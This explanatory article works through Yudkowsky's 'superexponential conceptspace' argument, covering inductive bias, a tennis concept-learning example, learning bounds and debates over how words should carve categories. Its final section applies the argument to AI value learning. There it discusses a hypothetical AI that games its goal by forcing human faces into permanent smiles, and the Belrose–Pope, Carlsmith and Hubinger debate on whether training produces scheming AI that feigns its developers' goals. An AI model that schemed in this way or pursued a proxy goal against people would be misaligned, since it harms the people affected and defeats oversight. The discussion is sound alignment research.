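# Conceptspace: Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible concepts

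## What conceptspace is and why a learner cannot search all of it

Conceptspace is the set of all possible ways to sort things into members and non-members of a category. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, introduced the name on 24 February 2008 in a blog post, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. He argues that conceptspace is so large that a learner has to favour a tiny share of it before seeing any evidence, and that anyone who coins a word therefore needs a reason for choosing that concept over others. The post is part of *A Human's Guide to Words*, a sequence on how minds form concepts. Most of the sequence is about language, but the counting argument comes from machine learning, and Yudkowsky later applied it to AI systems that must learn human concepts from examples.

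Concepts sort objects, which Yudkowsky represents as points in what he calls thingspace. An earlier post, *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, describes it as a space with at least one dimension for every characteristic an object can have, so that each possible object, whether or not it exists, is a single point. A robin's point has one coordinate for its mass, another for its volume and millions for its DNA. Some of the dimensions are redundant (density follows from mass and volume), and Yudkowsky concedes that thingspace may be too loosely defined to have a size, so one has to fix a finite list of attributes before counting anything.

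A concept, in the machine-learning sense, is a rule that accepts or rejects each point of thingspace. The things it accepts are its extension, and the rule that picks them out is its intension. In *Extensions and Intensions*, another post in the sequence, the extension of Yudkowsky's "tiger" concept is everything he calls a tiger, and the intension is the pattern of neurons that checks whether an incoming image is a tiger. Two different intensions can have the same extension. If every day is either sunny, cloudy or rainy, then "sunny days" and "days that are neither cloudy nor rainy" are the same days. Concepts in conceptspace are counted by extension, so these two descriptions count as one concept.

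With n yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^n possible things. Each concept either includes or excludes each of these things, so there are 2^(2^n) possible concepts. This formula appears in *Superexponential Conceptspace*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the posts. Two attributes allow 4 things and 16 concepts, while four allow 16 things and 65,536 concepts. Nine attributes allow only 512 things but 2^512 concepts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The growth is called "superexponential" because it is faster than any exponential with a fixed base.

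### The tennis example

Yudkowsky's worked example is a program that has to learn the concept "good days on which to play tennis". It is a cut-down version of one in Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, from the chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997). A day has a sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), an air temperature (warm or cold), a humidity (normal or high) and a wind (strong or weak), which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days. The program sees three of them:

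- Sunny, warm, high humidity, strong wind: good.
- Rainy, cold, high humidity, strong wind: bad.
- Sunny, warm, high humidity, weak wind: good.

Suppose the program can only represent rules with four entries, one for each attribute. Each entry either requires a particular value or is a "?", which accepts any value. The rule {?, Warm, High, ?} accepts warm, humid days whatever the sky and the wind. There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 such rules, and the program also needs one that rejects every day, which makes 109. These rules are its hypothesis space, the set of concepts it can represent.

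The program could list all 109 rules and strike out each one that gets an example wrong. The algorithm in Mitchell's chapter, candidate elimination, reaches the same result without the list. It relies on some rules being more general than others. For example, {Sunny, ?, ?, ?} accepts every day that {Sunny, Warm, ?, ?} accepts, and others too. The program stores only the most general and the most specific rules that fit the examples, because every other rule that fits lies between them. It changes a stored rule as little as possible, relaxing a specific rule that rejects a good day and tightening a general rule that accepts a bad one.

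At the start the most general rule is {?, ?, ?, ?} and the most specific is the one that rejects everything. The first good day turns the specific rule into {Sunny, Warm, High, Strong}. The bad day then breaks {?, ?, ?, ?}, and only two minimal repairs keep out the bad day while still admitting the good one: demand sun, or demand warmth. (Humidity and wind are no help, since the two days agree on both.) The third day, good in spite of its weak wind, relaxes the specific rule to {Sunny, Warm, High, ?}. Six rules survive:

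- {Sunny, Warm, High, ?}
- {Sunny, Warm, ?, ?}
- {Sunny, ?, High, ?}
- {?, Warm, High, ?}
- {Sunny, ?, ?, ?}
- {?, Warm, ?, ?}

All six rules reject every cold day that is not sunny. There are eight such days and the program has seen one, so the three examples are enough to classify seven of the 21 unseen days. Each of the other 14 is accepted by some of the rules and rejected by the rest. Three rules accept a sunny, warm day with normal humidity and three reject it, so it is a good day to ask about next.

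"Play when it is sunny or warm" fits all three examples, but no rule with four entries can express it. If that were the correct rule, two more good days, one sunny and cold and the other cloudy and warm, would eliminate all six remaining four-entry rules. The program could avoid this problem by representing every concept. A concept is a set of days, and 24 days form 2^24 = 16,777,216 sets. These include "sunny or warm" and all 109 restricted rules, along with a vast number of concepts that have no description shorter than a list of the days they contain.

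| Examples seen | Restricted rules left | Concepts left in the full space |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 16,777,216 |
| 1 | 16 | 8,388,608 |
| 2 | 12 | 4,194,304 |
| 3 | 6 | 2,097,152 |

Each example halves the full space, but of the 2^21 concepts that remain after three examples, exactly half include any given unseen day and half exclude it. Reversing how a remaining concept classifies one unseen day, say the cloudy, cold one with normal humidity and weak wind, gives another concept in the full space. The new concept still fits all three examples, because none of them was that day. The remaining concepts therefore form pairs that differ only on that day, and a vote among them is tied until the day appears as an example. This pairing fails in the restricted space, because the reversed concept usually can't be written with four entries.

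In a 1980 technical report on the need for biases in learning generalizations, Mitchell argued that a program whose only standard is consistency with its examples has no basis for classifying anything else. Mitchell called any further basis it uses bias. The 1997 chapter defines a learner's inductive bias precisely, as a minimal set of assumptions that, added to the examples, would make its guesses follow deductively. If candidate elimination answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, its only assumption is that the true concept is in the hypothesis space.

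How many new cases a learner can classify depends on how much it assumes. On the tennis data, a program that only memorises its examples assumes nothing and classifies none of the 21 unseen days. Candidate elimination classifies seven. A program that always adopts the most specific surviving rule answers "no" for all 21, but nothing in the three examples shows that these answers are right.

A learner that starts with no bias cannot get one from experience by noticing which kinds of rule worked before. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with a general version of the same count. With n inputs and k possible labels, k^(n−m) functions fit m observations, and these divide equally among the k labels at every unseen input. The paper then treats each past problem as one observation and its complete solution as the label. Among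 the functions that fit the past problems, every possible solution to the next problem appears equally often, so a learner with no bias about problems gains nothing from having solved many. The same is true of evolution in the paper's toy model, where creatures compute functions and die if they give a wrong output. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

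### Forty attributes

With only 24 possible days, a learner could wait to see them all. That is hopeless in Yudkowsky's larger case, where each thing has forty yes-or-no attributes, which take five bytes to describe. Those attributes allow 2^40 possible things, about 1.1 trillion, and 2^(2^40) concepts, a number with some 331 billion digits. The restricted format still allows only 3^40 + 1 rules, about 12 quintillion, because a rule can require, forbid or leave out each attribute.

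Yudkowsky says a learner needs 64 examples to find the right restricted rule. This assumes that each new example fits about half of the remaining rules, as in a well-played game of twenty questions. Sixty-four even splits can distinguish 2^64 rules, which is enough because there are 3^40 restricted rules, a little more than 2^63.

The figure of 64 examples is far too low if the examples arrive by chance. Only one restricted rule in eleven million accepts any given thing, so at first a negative example eliminates almost no rules and a positive one eliminates nearly all of them. A learner that already has one positive example and can choose its own questions needs only forty. For each attribute, it changes that attribute and asks whether the result still belongs. Finding the first positive example may be harder, since a rule that fixes all forty attributes accepts only one thing in a trillion.

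There is a standard guarantee that needs no even splits. Suppose the examples come independently from some fixed distribution, and the learner returns any rule in its hypothesis space H that fits m of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution, provided that

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a short proof. A rule with error above ε gets a random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and gets m random examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets all m examples right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

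For the restricted rules, ln|H| is about 44, so an error of 10% at 95% confidence takes about 470 examples. That is more than the 64 that were supposed to identify the exact rule, and it yields only an approximately correct one, but it is still a manageable amount of data. For the full space, ln|H| is 2^40 × ln 2, and the formula gives 7.6 trillion examples, about seven times as many as there are things. The formula is only a sufficient condition, but it doesn't overstate the requirement by much. A learner that treats all concepts alike is right half the time on things it hasn't seen, so if all things are equally likely to come up, it has to see about 80% of them, some 880 billion, before its expected error falls to 10%.

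These figures make precise the post's claim that learning "is nearly all inductive bias". Singling out one concept in the full space takes 2^40 yes-or-no answers, and the restricted format supplies all but about 64 of them before the learner sees any examples. In the tennis case, the format eliminates 16,777,107 concepts and the three examples eliminate another 103. The idea that bias can be measured in a way that bears on a learner's performance goes back at least to Haussler's *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (1986), whose test cases included conjunctive rules like these.

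The measured size of a learner's inductive bias depends on the starting space of possibilities, and a smaller space would give a smaller number for the same learner. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023), which also measures inductive bias in bits, reports values many orders of magnitude above the number of parameters in practical models. The paper attributes these values to its starting space, which includes every function below a certain frequency limit, and adds that the functions a program of reasonable size could compute may fill only a small part of that space.

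### Ruling concepts out or ranking them

A learner that can represent every concept can still learn one before seeing every possible example, if it gives some concepts more weight than others from the start. The post's claim that fully general learners "can't learn concepts until they've seen every possible example" is therefore too strong. It holds only for a learner that gives the same weight to every concept that fits the examples seen so far. Mitchell already separates biases that rule concepts out from biases that only rank them.

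The tennis program can show the difference. Suppose its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data, spreads one half evenly over the 109 restricted rules and the other half evenly over all 16,777,216 concepts, so that no concept has probability zero. Suppose also that the true rule is "sunny days", and that the program has seen ten days that rule out every other restricted rule. (Yudkowsky's three examples and one sunny, cold day with normal humidity would be enough to do that.) The rule still has its starting weight of 1/218, or 0.0046. The half spread over the full space has halved with each example, to about 0.0005. The program is now about 90% sure of the rule, and predicts each of the 14 unseen days with about 95% confidence. Exactly half of the surviving concepts disagree with the rule on any one of those days, but they have little probability between them. If a later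 day breaks the rule, the program falls back on the full space and is no worse off than a learner without bias.

A more general scheme gives each concept a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its description length, the number of bits in its shortest description in some fixed language. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a preference of this kind a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard restriction of the hypothesis space. A known bound covers it. With probability at least 1 − δ, a concept h to which the prior gives weight P(h) satisfies

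error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The bound depends on the weight of the concept that the learner settles on, not on the size of the hypothesis space. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) draws the same conclusion for infinite hypothesis spaces. With forty attributes and about 2,400 examples, we can be 95% confident that a concept with a 64-bit description has a true error rate within ten percentage points of its error rate on the examples. A concept that takes a trillion bits to list gets no useful guarantee from any realistic amount of data. The bound also tolerates some errors on the examples, whereas in candidate elimination a single mislabelled day permanently removes the true rule.

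A soft bias can work better in practice too. Wilson fitted curves to data from three problems of varying complexity, using a second-order polynomial (a hard restriction), a fifteenth-order polynomial, and a fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty that grew with the order of each term. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others on all three problems at every sample size, because it used its higher-order terms only when they were needed to fit the data.

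A learner of this kind also doesn't have to go through all 2^(2^40) concepts. It can try short descriptions first and stop long before it reaches the patternless concepts. So Yudkowsky's remark that people "only even think about highly regular concepts" still holds after the correction, as a description of which concepts a learner considers rather than which it could in principle represent.

The weights still have to be chosen. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a paper on the limiting case in which the descriptions are computer programs, locates such a learner's restrictive assumptions in its prior. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that the guarantees for weighted learners are relative to the chosen weights, and that a version of the no-free-lunch result still applies to them on infinite domains. Preferring short descriptions doesn't settle the choice, because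 a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can pass for a preference for simplicity if the code gives the shortest names to the concepts that prior makes most probable.

Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. The function x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taking remainders on division by 19, fits the same three observations but returns 9 for 0. This function and the one most people would guess each belong to a family of 361 functions, so family size gives no reason to prefer either. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring the length of a description relative to the information a learner already has, so that a concept counts as simple if it can be described briefly given that information.

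## How words pick out a few useful concepts

A learner that can consider only a tiny share of conceptspace has to choose that share well, and so does anyone who coins a word. Yudkowsky gave his rule for choosing in two posts. *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (23 February 2008) advises drawing boundaries around regions of thingspace with unusually high probability density. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, published the next day, adds that the boundaries must be simple.

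Density is "unusually" high where a combination of attributes is more common than the frequency of each attribute alone would suggest. Yudkowsky's example is the old definition of a human as a mortal, featherless biped. The word "human" is useful because a featherless biped that talks is far more likely than most things to have broad nails and to die if it drinks hemlock.

### What a word saves

Mutual information measures how much one attribute reveals about another. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out its value, if one asks the best possible questions. The mutual information of X and Y is the number of questions one saves by asking about both together:

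I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Suppose X has eight equally likely values and Y has four. Identifying X takes three yes-or-no questions, and identifying Y separately takes two. But if X and Y are always both odd or both even, identifying both takes four questions instead of five, because knowing X rules out half the values of Y. The question saved corresponds to one bit of mutual information, which would be zero if X and Y were independent.

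Yudkowsky's example is "wiggin", a made-up word for a person with green eyes and black hair. An efficient code gives something with probability p a name of log₂(1/p) bits, so common things get short names. Suppose half of people have black hair, which takes 1 bit to mention, and one in 16 has green eyes, which takes 4. If the traits are independent, one person in 32 is a wiggin, so a word for wiggins takes 5 bits, the same as naming the two traits separately. If every green-eyed person has black hair, one person in 16 is a wiggin and the word takes only 4 bits.

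In that extreme case, "green-eyed" would do just as well, since it picks out the same people. If only three-quarters of green-eyed people have black hair, the two descriptions no longer pick out the same people, and a word for the combination takes 4.4 bits instead of 5. The savings are also rare. Even in the extreme case, the mutual information between eye colour and hair colour is only about 0.07 bits, because it is averaged over the whole population and most people aren't wiggins.

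A word can be useful even if its defining traits are independent, as long as the combination predicts something else. Yudkowsky's example is "wiggin", a word for a person with green eyes and black hair. If half of all people like ketchup but every wiggin does, then anyone who notices that a person has these traits also learns that the person likes ketchup, which is one more bit of information. If the two traits predict neither each other nor anything else, he calls the word "a lie", because he thinks defining a word amounts to promising that it will help with inferences or shorten messages.

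### Why density is not enough

The tightest boundary one can draw is a list of the things already observed. Suppose a learner in the world of forty yes-or-no attributes has met a thousand different people who have the same values for twenty attributes and vary at random in the other twenty. A rule that requires the twenty shared values covers 2^20 possible things, about a million, and the learner has seen about one in a thousand of them. A boundary around only those thousand people contains nothing unobserved, so it is about a thousand times denser. But the next person will almost certainly fall outside it, and the learner can then infer nothing about them.

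The list is also no shorter than the observations. At 40 bits per person, it takes 40,000 bits. Stating the rule takes about 64 bits, and describing each person then takes only 20 more, for a total of about 20,000. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Socrates, who isn't shaped exactly like anyone who drank hemlock before him. Predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates requires a simple boundary that includes people of slightly different shapes.

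Yudkowsky concedes that his rule is "a bit chicken-and-eggish". Nobody can estimate a region's density without first dividing thingspace up a little, and someone who already knew the whole probability distribution could make every inference without categories. The density in the rule is therefore a learner's estimate, which depends partly on the categories the learner already uses.

He also uses the size of conceptspace to argue against arbitrary definitions. Proposing "wiggin" for no reason, he writes, is like a detective with no evidence asking whether some particular stranger committed the murders. A commenter replied that nobody would think of such a definition without some reason, even a very weak one. The size of conceptspace also supports this argument less than the analogy suggests. Of all the concepts over forty attributes, only 3,120 fix exactly two attributes, as "wiggin" does,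 and singling out one of those takes less than 12 bits. "Wiggin" is a very simple concept, and its fault is that there is no unusual density inside its boundary.

### Which concepts people find simple

Long before Yudkowsky's posts, psychologists were measuring which concepts people learn easily. *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, 1961) used sets of eight items that varied in three yes-or-no attributes, such as large or small, black or white, and square or triangular. People had to learn which four items belonged to a category. There are 70 ways to choose four items out of eight, but only six types if swapping attributes, or the two values of an attribute, doesn't count as a difference. The table gives an example of each type and the number of times attributes appear in its shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not".

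| Type | The four members | Mentions in the shortest formula |
|---|---|---|
| I | Black figures | 1 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 4 |
| III | Large black figures and small squares | 4 |
| IV | Figures with at least two of: large, black, square | 5 |
| V | Black figures, but with the small white triangle instead of the small black one | 6 |
| VI | Figures with exactly one or all three of: large, black, square | 10 |

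People found type I easiest and type II next easiest. Types III, IV and V were harder than type II and about as hard as each other, and type VI was the hardest. In type VI, changing any single attribute moves a figure into the other group, so no partial rule helps and people more or less have to memorise the answers.

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, extended the comparison to all 41 types of concept with three or four attributes and two, three or four members. Participants learned to recognise "species" of amoeba that differed in features such as the size and shape of the nucleus. The length of a concept's shortest formula predicted how hard the concept was to learn. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, considered this an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to concepts that aren't built from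 yes-or-no attributes.

The difficulty order persists with practice. *Classification errors and response times over multiple distributed sessions as a function of category structure* reports an experiment on the same six types, using drawings of flasks that varied in size, shape and colour, in which the order held in all three sessions.

Formula length can't be the whole explanation, though. Types II and III tie at four mentions, yet people find type II easier, perhaps because it lets them ignore size. When the attributes are hard to attend to separately, like the brightness and saturation of a colour, type II becomes harder than types III, IV and V. This reversal is predicted by models in which a learner doesn't search for a short formula but stores individual examples and compares new cases with them. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, Feldman's later review, argues that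 such theories have neglected a real tendency to minimise complexity. Either way, the experiments support a preference for concepts that are simple in terms of the attributes a person can readily pick out. It is only a preference, since people can learn even type VI if they see enough examples.

### Distance and the ugly duckling

Talk of dense regions seems to require a measure of distance, and a commenter on the first post asked which one Yudkowsky had in mind. For example, measured in a straight line, the point (2, 2, 2) is 1.7 away from (1, 1, 1), while (4, 1, 1) is 3 away. If one adds up the differences along each dimension instead, both points are 3 away. Yudkowsky answered that some ways of drawing boundaries need no distance, and that for the others a standard trick is to rescale every dimension to have a standard deviation of 1. He called the trick ad hoc, and the commenter pointed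 out that it still leaves open which distance formula to use.

The wiggin calculation avoids the problem because it uses only the frequencies of traits and their combinations. But somebody has to choose the list of traits it starts from.

Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose we treat every concept as a trait, and measure how alike two things are by the number of concepts that include both. Among the 24 days of the tennis example, a concept that includes two particular days can include or exclude each of the other 22, so there are 2^22 = 4,194,304 such concepts. The number is the same for any two days. By this measure, a sunny, warm, humid day with strong wind is as similar to a day that differs only in having weak wind as it is to a day that differs in every respect. The theorem gets its name because a cygnet likewise resembles a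 duckling as much as two ducklings resemble each other.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the theorem as related to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and logic alone gives no reason to expect the next one to be green.

The restricted rules of the tennis program do distinguish similar days from different ones. Two days that differ only in their wind share eight of the 109 rules, while two days that differ in every attribute share only the rule that accepts every day. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson (2022) defends a more general solution that gives some properties more weight than others. The tennis program in effect gives its 109 rules a weight of one and every other concept a weight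 of zero.

Blumson doubts that one can get the same result by using logical form to decide which properties exist. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, accepted properties formed with "and" but not with "or". But "sunny" is logically equivalent to "sunny, or both sunny and warm", which is formed with "or". Blumson shows that Armstrong's restrictions leave each thing with at most one property, so no two different things have anything in common. The tennis format avoids this problem because it starts from four chosen attributes and doesn't ban "or" as such.

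Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Goodman thought they reflect what is important to us, while David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. Blumson's solution is compatible with either view.

### Words for what people want

Some of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that importance matters in deciding which concepts get words. One imagined collecting vanadium, an element found in some rocks, and being able to carry only small rocks home. A rock's size is unrelated to its vanadium content, but the collector still wants a word, "Sparg", for a small rock that contains vanadium. The commenter asked whether "Sparg" is a lie. Another wanted a word for red flowers because they like red flowers. A third objected to judging a language by its average message length, because some messages, such as a warning about a tiger, are rare but urgent.

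Yudkowsky replied that "Sparg" does predict something. Anyone who watches the collector come home will notice that the rocks he carries are small and contain vanadium far more often than rocks in general. Where a rock ends up is also a fact about it, though not a physical property. This reply lets "Sparg" pass the rule, but it makes the rule much easier to satisfy, because almost any word that somebody has a use for will predict something about that person's behaviour. Only words that nobody has a use for, like "wiggin", clearly fail.

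Scott Alexander (2014), in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories*, gives purposes a larger role. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagines telling King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon has a coastal ministry with ships and an inland one with hunters on horseback, and he wants to know which should handle whale oil. This gives him a good reason to group whales with fish, and learning about their genes or tiny hairs needn't change his mind. Alexander compares categories to national borders, which can be foolish but not factually incorrect. A "fish" category of herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid because it serves nobody's purposes. Alexander uses this argument to defend classifying people as men or women by how they identify, which he says is not a factual error and can greatly relieve distress.

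Zack Davis replied to Alexander on LessWrong in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), without naming him. He later called the post a "stealth reply" in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context for My Philosophy of Language Agenda*. Davis agrees that values influence categories, but only by determining which attributes a person pays attention to. Once those are fixed, the clusters depend on the world. Dolphins cluster with fish by fins and body shape, and with mammals by most other traits. A sailor's word that covers both dolphins and salmon is fine for predicting fins, but someone who used it to infer that dolphins probably lay eggs, because 97% of fish species do, would be wrong.

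Davis uses job titles to measure how much information a bad category loses. Suppose two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title. A job's title then reveals whether its pay is high or low, and the mutual information between title and pay is 0.918 bits. If employers give grand titles to half of the badly paid jobs and change nothing else, the mutual information falls to 0.25 bits. Some workers may enjoy their new titles, but jobseekers can learn much less about pay from a job's title.

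Two categories can carry the same number of bits but differ in usefulness, as Davis shows in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). For a whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely, learning whether it is odd or even gives one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 4. The low–high division is more useful for estimating the number's size. It reduces the average squared error of the best guess from 5.25 to 1.25, while the odd–even division reduces it only to 5. Someone who cared about parity would prefer the odd–even division, so this measure of a good category still depends on what a person wants to predict. Davis accepts that the dependence can be complicated. For example, "poison" is a natural category for anyone who wants to avoid dying, but it looks arbitrary to a chemist with no interest in human health.

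Davis rejects changing a boundary for reasons unrelated to prediction. Suppose a seller delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars, with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. The seller explains that "gold" on his receipts includes silver bars with odd serial numbers. Davis argues that a buyer who knows this is in the same position as a buyer who knows that the seller lies about a third of the bars he calls gold. In both cases the receipt carries less information than it would under the ordinary definition, and the seller profits.

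The calculation shows how much information a listener loses from such a boundary, but not whether the loss is justified. "Deception" is also a strong word for a definition that everyone knows about, since the listener has less information but no false beliefs. The two sides are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. According to Davis, Alexander wrote in a note added in December 2019 that the territory usually limits plausible definitions to a few. They still disagree about whether a benefit such as relieving distress can justify a category that predicts less well.

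Davis also has to explain why anyone should care about the attributes that dolphins share with mammals. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021) he answers that common ancestry predicts far more than living in the water does, including features that nobody had in mind when they first grouped the animals. A dolphin's DNA affects its blowhole, flippers, eyelids and number of bones. A blowhole is evidence of flippers to someone who doesn't know what the animal is, but once they know it is a dolphin, they learn nothing more about its flippers from the blowhole. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Davis considers conditional independence a deeper explanation than density, because it explains why the clusters exist instead of assuming a space in which they appear. He adds that the explanation is incomplete, since it doesn't cover where the variables come from.

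## Which concept an AI system learns from examples

In *Magical Categories* (August 2008), Yudkowsky used the size of conceptspace to argue against a plan for safe AI by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001, Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human, so a tiny smiley face certainly wouldn't fool it.

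Yudkowsky argues that the training examples don't rule out counting a molecular smiley face as a smile. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. He imagines a program trained on eleven labelled images, with three smiles marked positive and eight images of frowns, cats and vehicles marked negative. The program is then given eleven new images, including a real smile, two molecular smiley faces and a couple of galaxies. There are 2^11 = 2,048 ways to sort the new images, all compatible with the old labels. A person would accept only the real smile, but the program might accept the molecular smiley faces too. The correct sorting is the one the person wanted, but which one the program produces depends on its inductive bias.

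More photographs of the same kind may not help. A learner is guaranteed to make few errors after enough examples only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, and no ordinary collection of photographs contains a molecular smiley face. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classified 100 photographs they had set aside for testing. When the Pentagon tested the network, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy days.

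Yudkowsky also argues that the examples can't contain everything that determines a concept's boundary. People reject the molecular smiley face because of what they want the machine to do, which plays no part in labelling ordinary photographs. His other example is Terri Schiavo, who had severe brain damage and was on life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. This argument is separate from the one about the number of possible concepts, which shows that labels alone don't determine the concept, but not that a system's bias will favour the wrong one.

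Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, commented about sixteen years later that the post relies on counting arguments against good generalisation and is too pessimistic about inductive biases. He asked a language model about the molecular smiley face, and the model drew the boundary where a person would. Yudkowsky had also ridiculed the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now uses a neural network trained on board positions.

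The complaint about counting is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky says that the choice among concepts that fit the examples is "a matter of inductive bias". He uses the count to show that a learner needs a bias, not which bias it will have. Turner's test is evidence against the claim that a machine can't learn this boundary from data. But a language model has much more information than eleven labels, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing in which people explain what they value and argue about odd cases, perhaps including this one.

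Recognising a concept also differs from pursuing it, as Yudkowsky himself says near the end of the post. Suppose an AI learned exactly which expressions Hibbard would call smiles, and its goal was to produce them. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. The answer from Turner's language model showed that the model had the concept, but it is little evidence of what a powerful system would do with that concept. In the comments, one critic said that a model trained to please human raters would naturally give the answer they like. A defender objected that this assumes the model is trying to get high ratings, an assumption Turner has long disputed.

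### Counting functions or counting programs

Belrose and Pope (2024) make Turner's complaint in more detail in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They respond to a report by Joe Carlsmith on scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' goals. One argument in the report is that far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than not, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false.

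In one case, a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^100,000,000 functions assign one of these sums to every pair. Of these, 19,999^99,999,008 fit the examples. A function picked at random from those that fit would get about one new sum in 20,000 right. Real networks, however, do generalise to new additions. Wider networks can represent more functions, most of them bad, yet they generalise at least as well as narrow ones.

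Networks can also represent the bad functions, which fit the training examples but fail on new cases. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for getting a separate set of cases wrong. These networks classified nearly all their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new cases, while ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new cases right. So the bias of these networks favors some functions over others without ruling out the bad ones.

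Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. But the probabilities then depend on how we describe the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

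Carlsmith agrees that the argument about scheming isn't rigorous, but he thinks the parallel shows less than Belrose and Pope suppose. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think he probably went to a Chinese one. If we then learn that he played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we can infer that he likes golf, but not much about what he eats. Similarly, we can infer from the fact that networks generalise that training has a useful bias about functions. To apply this to scheming, someone has to say what that bias is and whether it also works against schemers. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about the bias would quickly outweigh any count.

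Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted algorithms, the different ways of computing a function, rather than functions. Suppose a program can occupy one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A table of the training examples might take up half of it, leaving 4 million bits that could contain anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 such programs. A general rule that takes only 1,000 bits leaves 7,999,000 bits free for comments and unused code, so there are 2^7,999,000 programs that follow it. Programs that follow the rule vastly outnumber programs that memorise the examples, so this count correctly predicts generalisation.

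Counting programs in this way amounts to a soft bias towards functions with short descriptions. Belrose answered that this is an argument about simplicity rather than counting, and saw no reason to expect it to carry over from computer programs to neural networks. Hubinger said he had no airtight argument that deception is likely. Both sides needed a measurement of which functions a network's possible settings compute.

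### What a network computes with random weights

Mingard, Rees and colleagues had made such a measurement on a small scale in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 128 things and 2^128 concepts, about 3 × 10^38. They randomly set the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, a hundred million times and recorded which concept the network computed each time. These frequencies approximate the network's prior. To estimate a concept's complexity, K, they wrote its 128 answers as a string of bits and measured how compressible the string was.

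In networks built from one common kind of unit, they could also weaken the bias toward simple concepts by drawing the random starting weights from a wider distribution. They mainly compared standard deviations of 1 and 8. With each, they trained networks until the networks classified 64 of the 128 things correctly, then tested them on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starts.

About 18 billion billion concepts (2^64) fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test. When the target concept was simple, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 did much better than those with a standard deviation of 8. Both did badly when the target was very complex. For simple and moderately complex targets, the networks with the smaller standard deviation typically learned concepts simpler than the target, while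 the others typically learned more complex ones.

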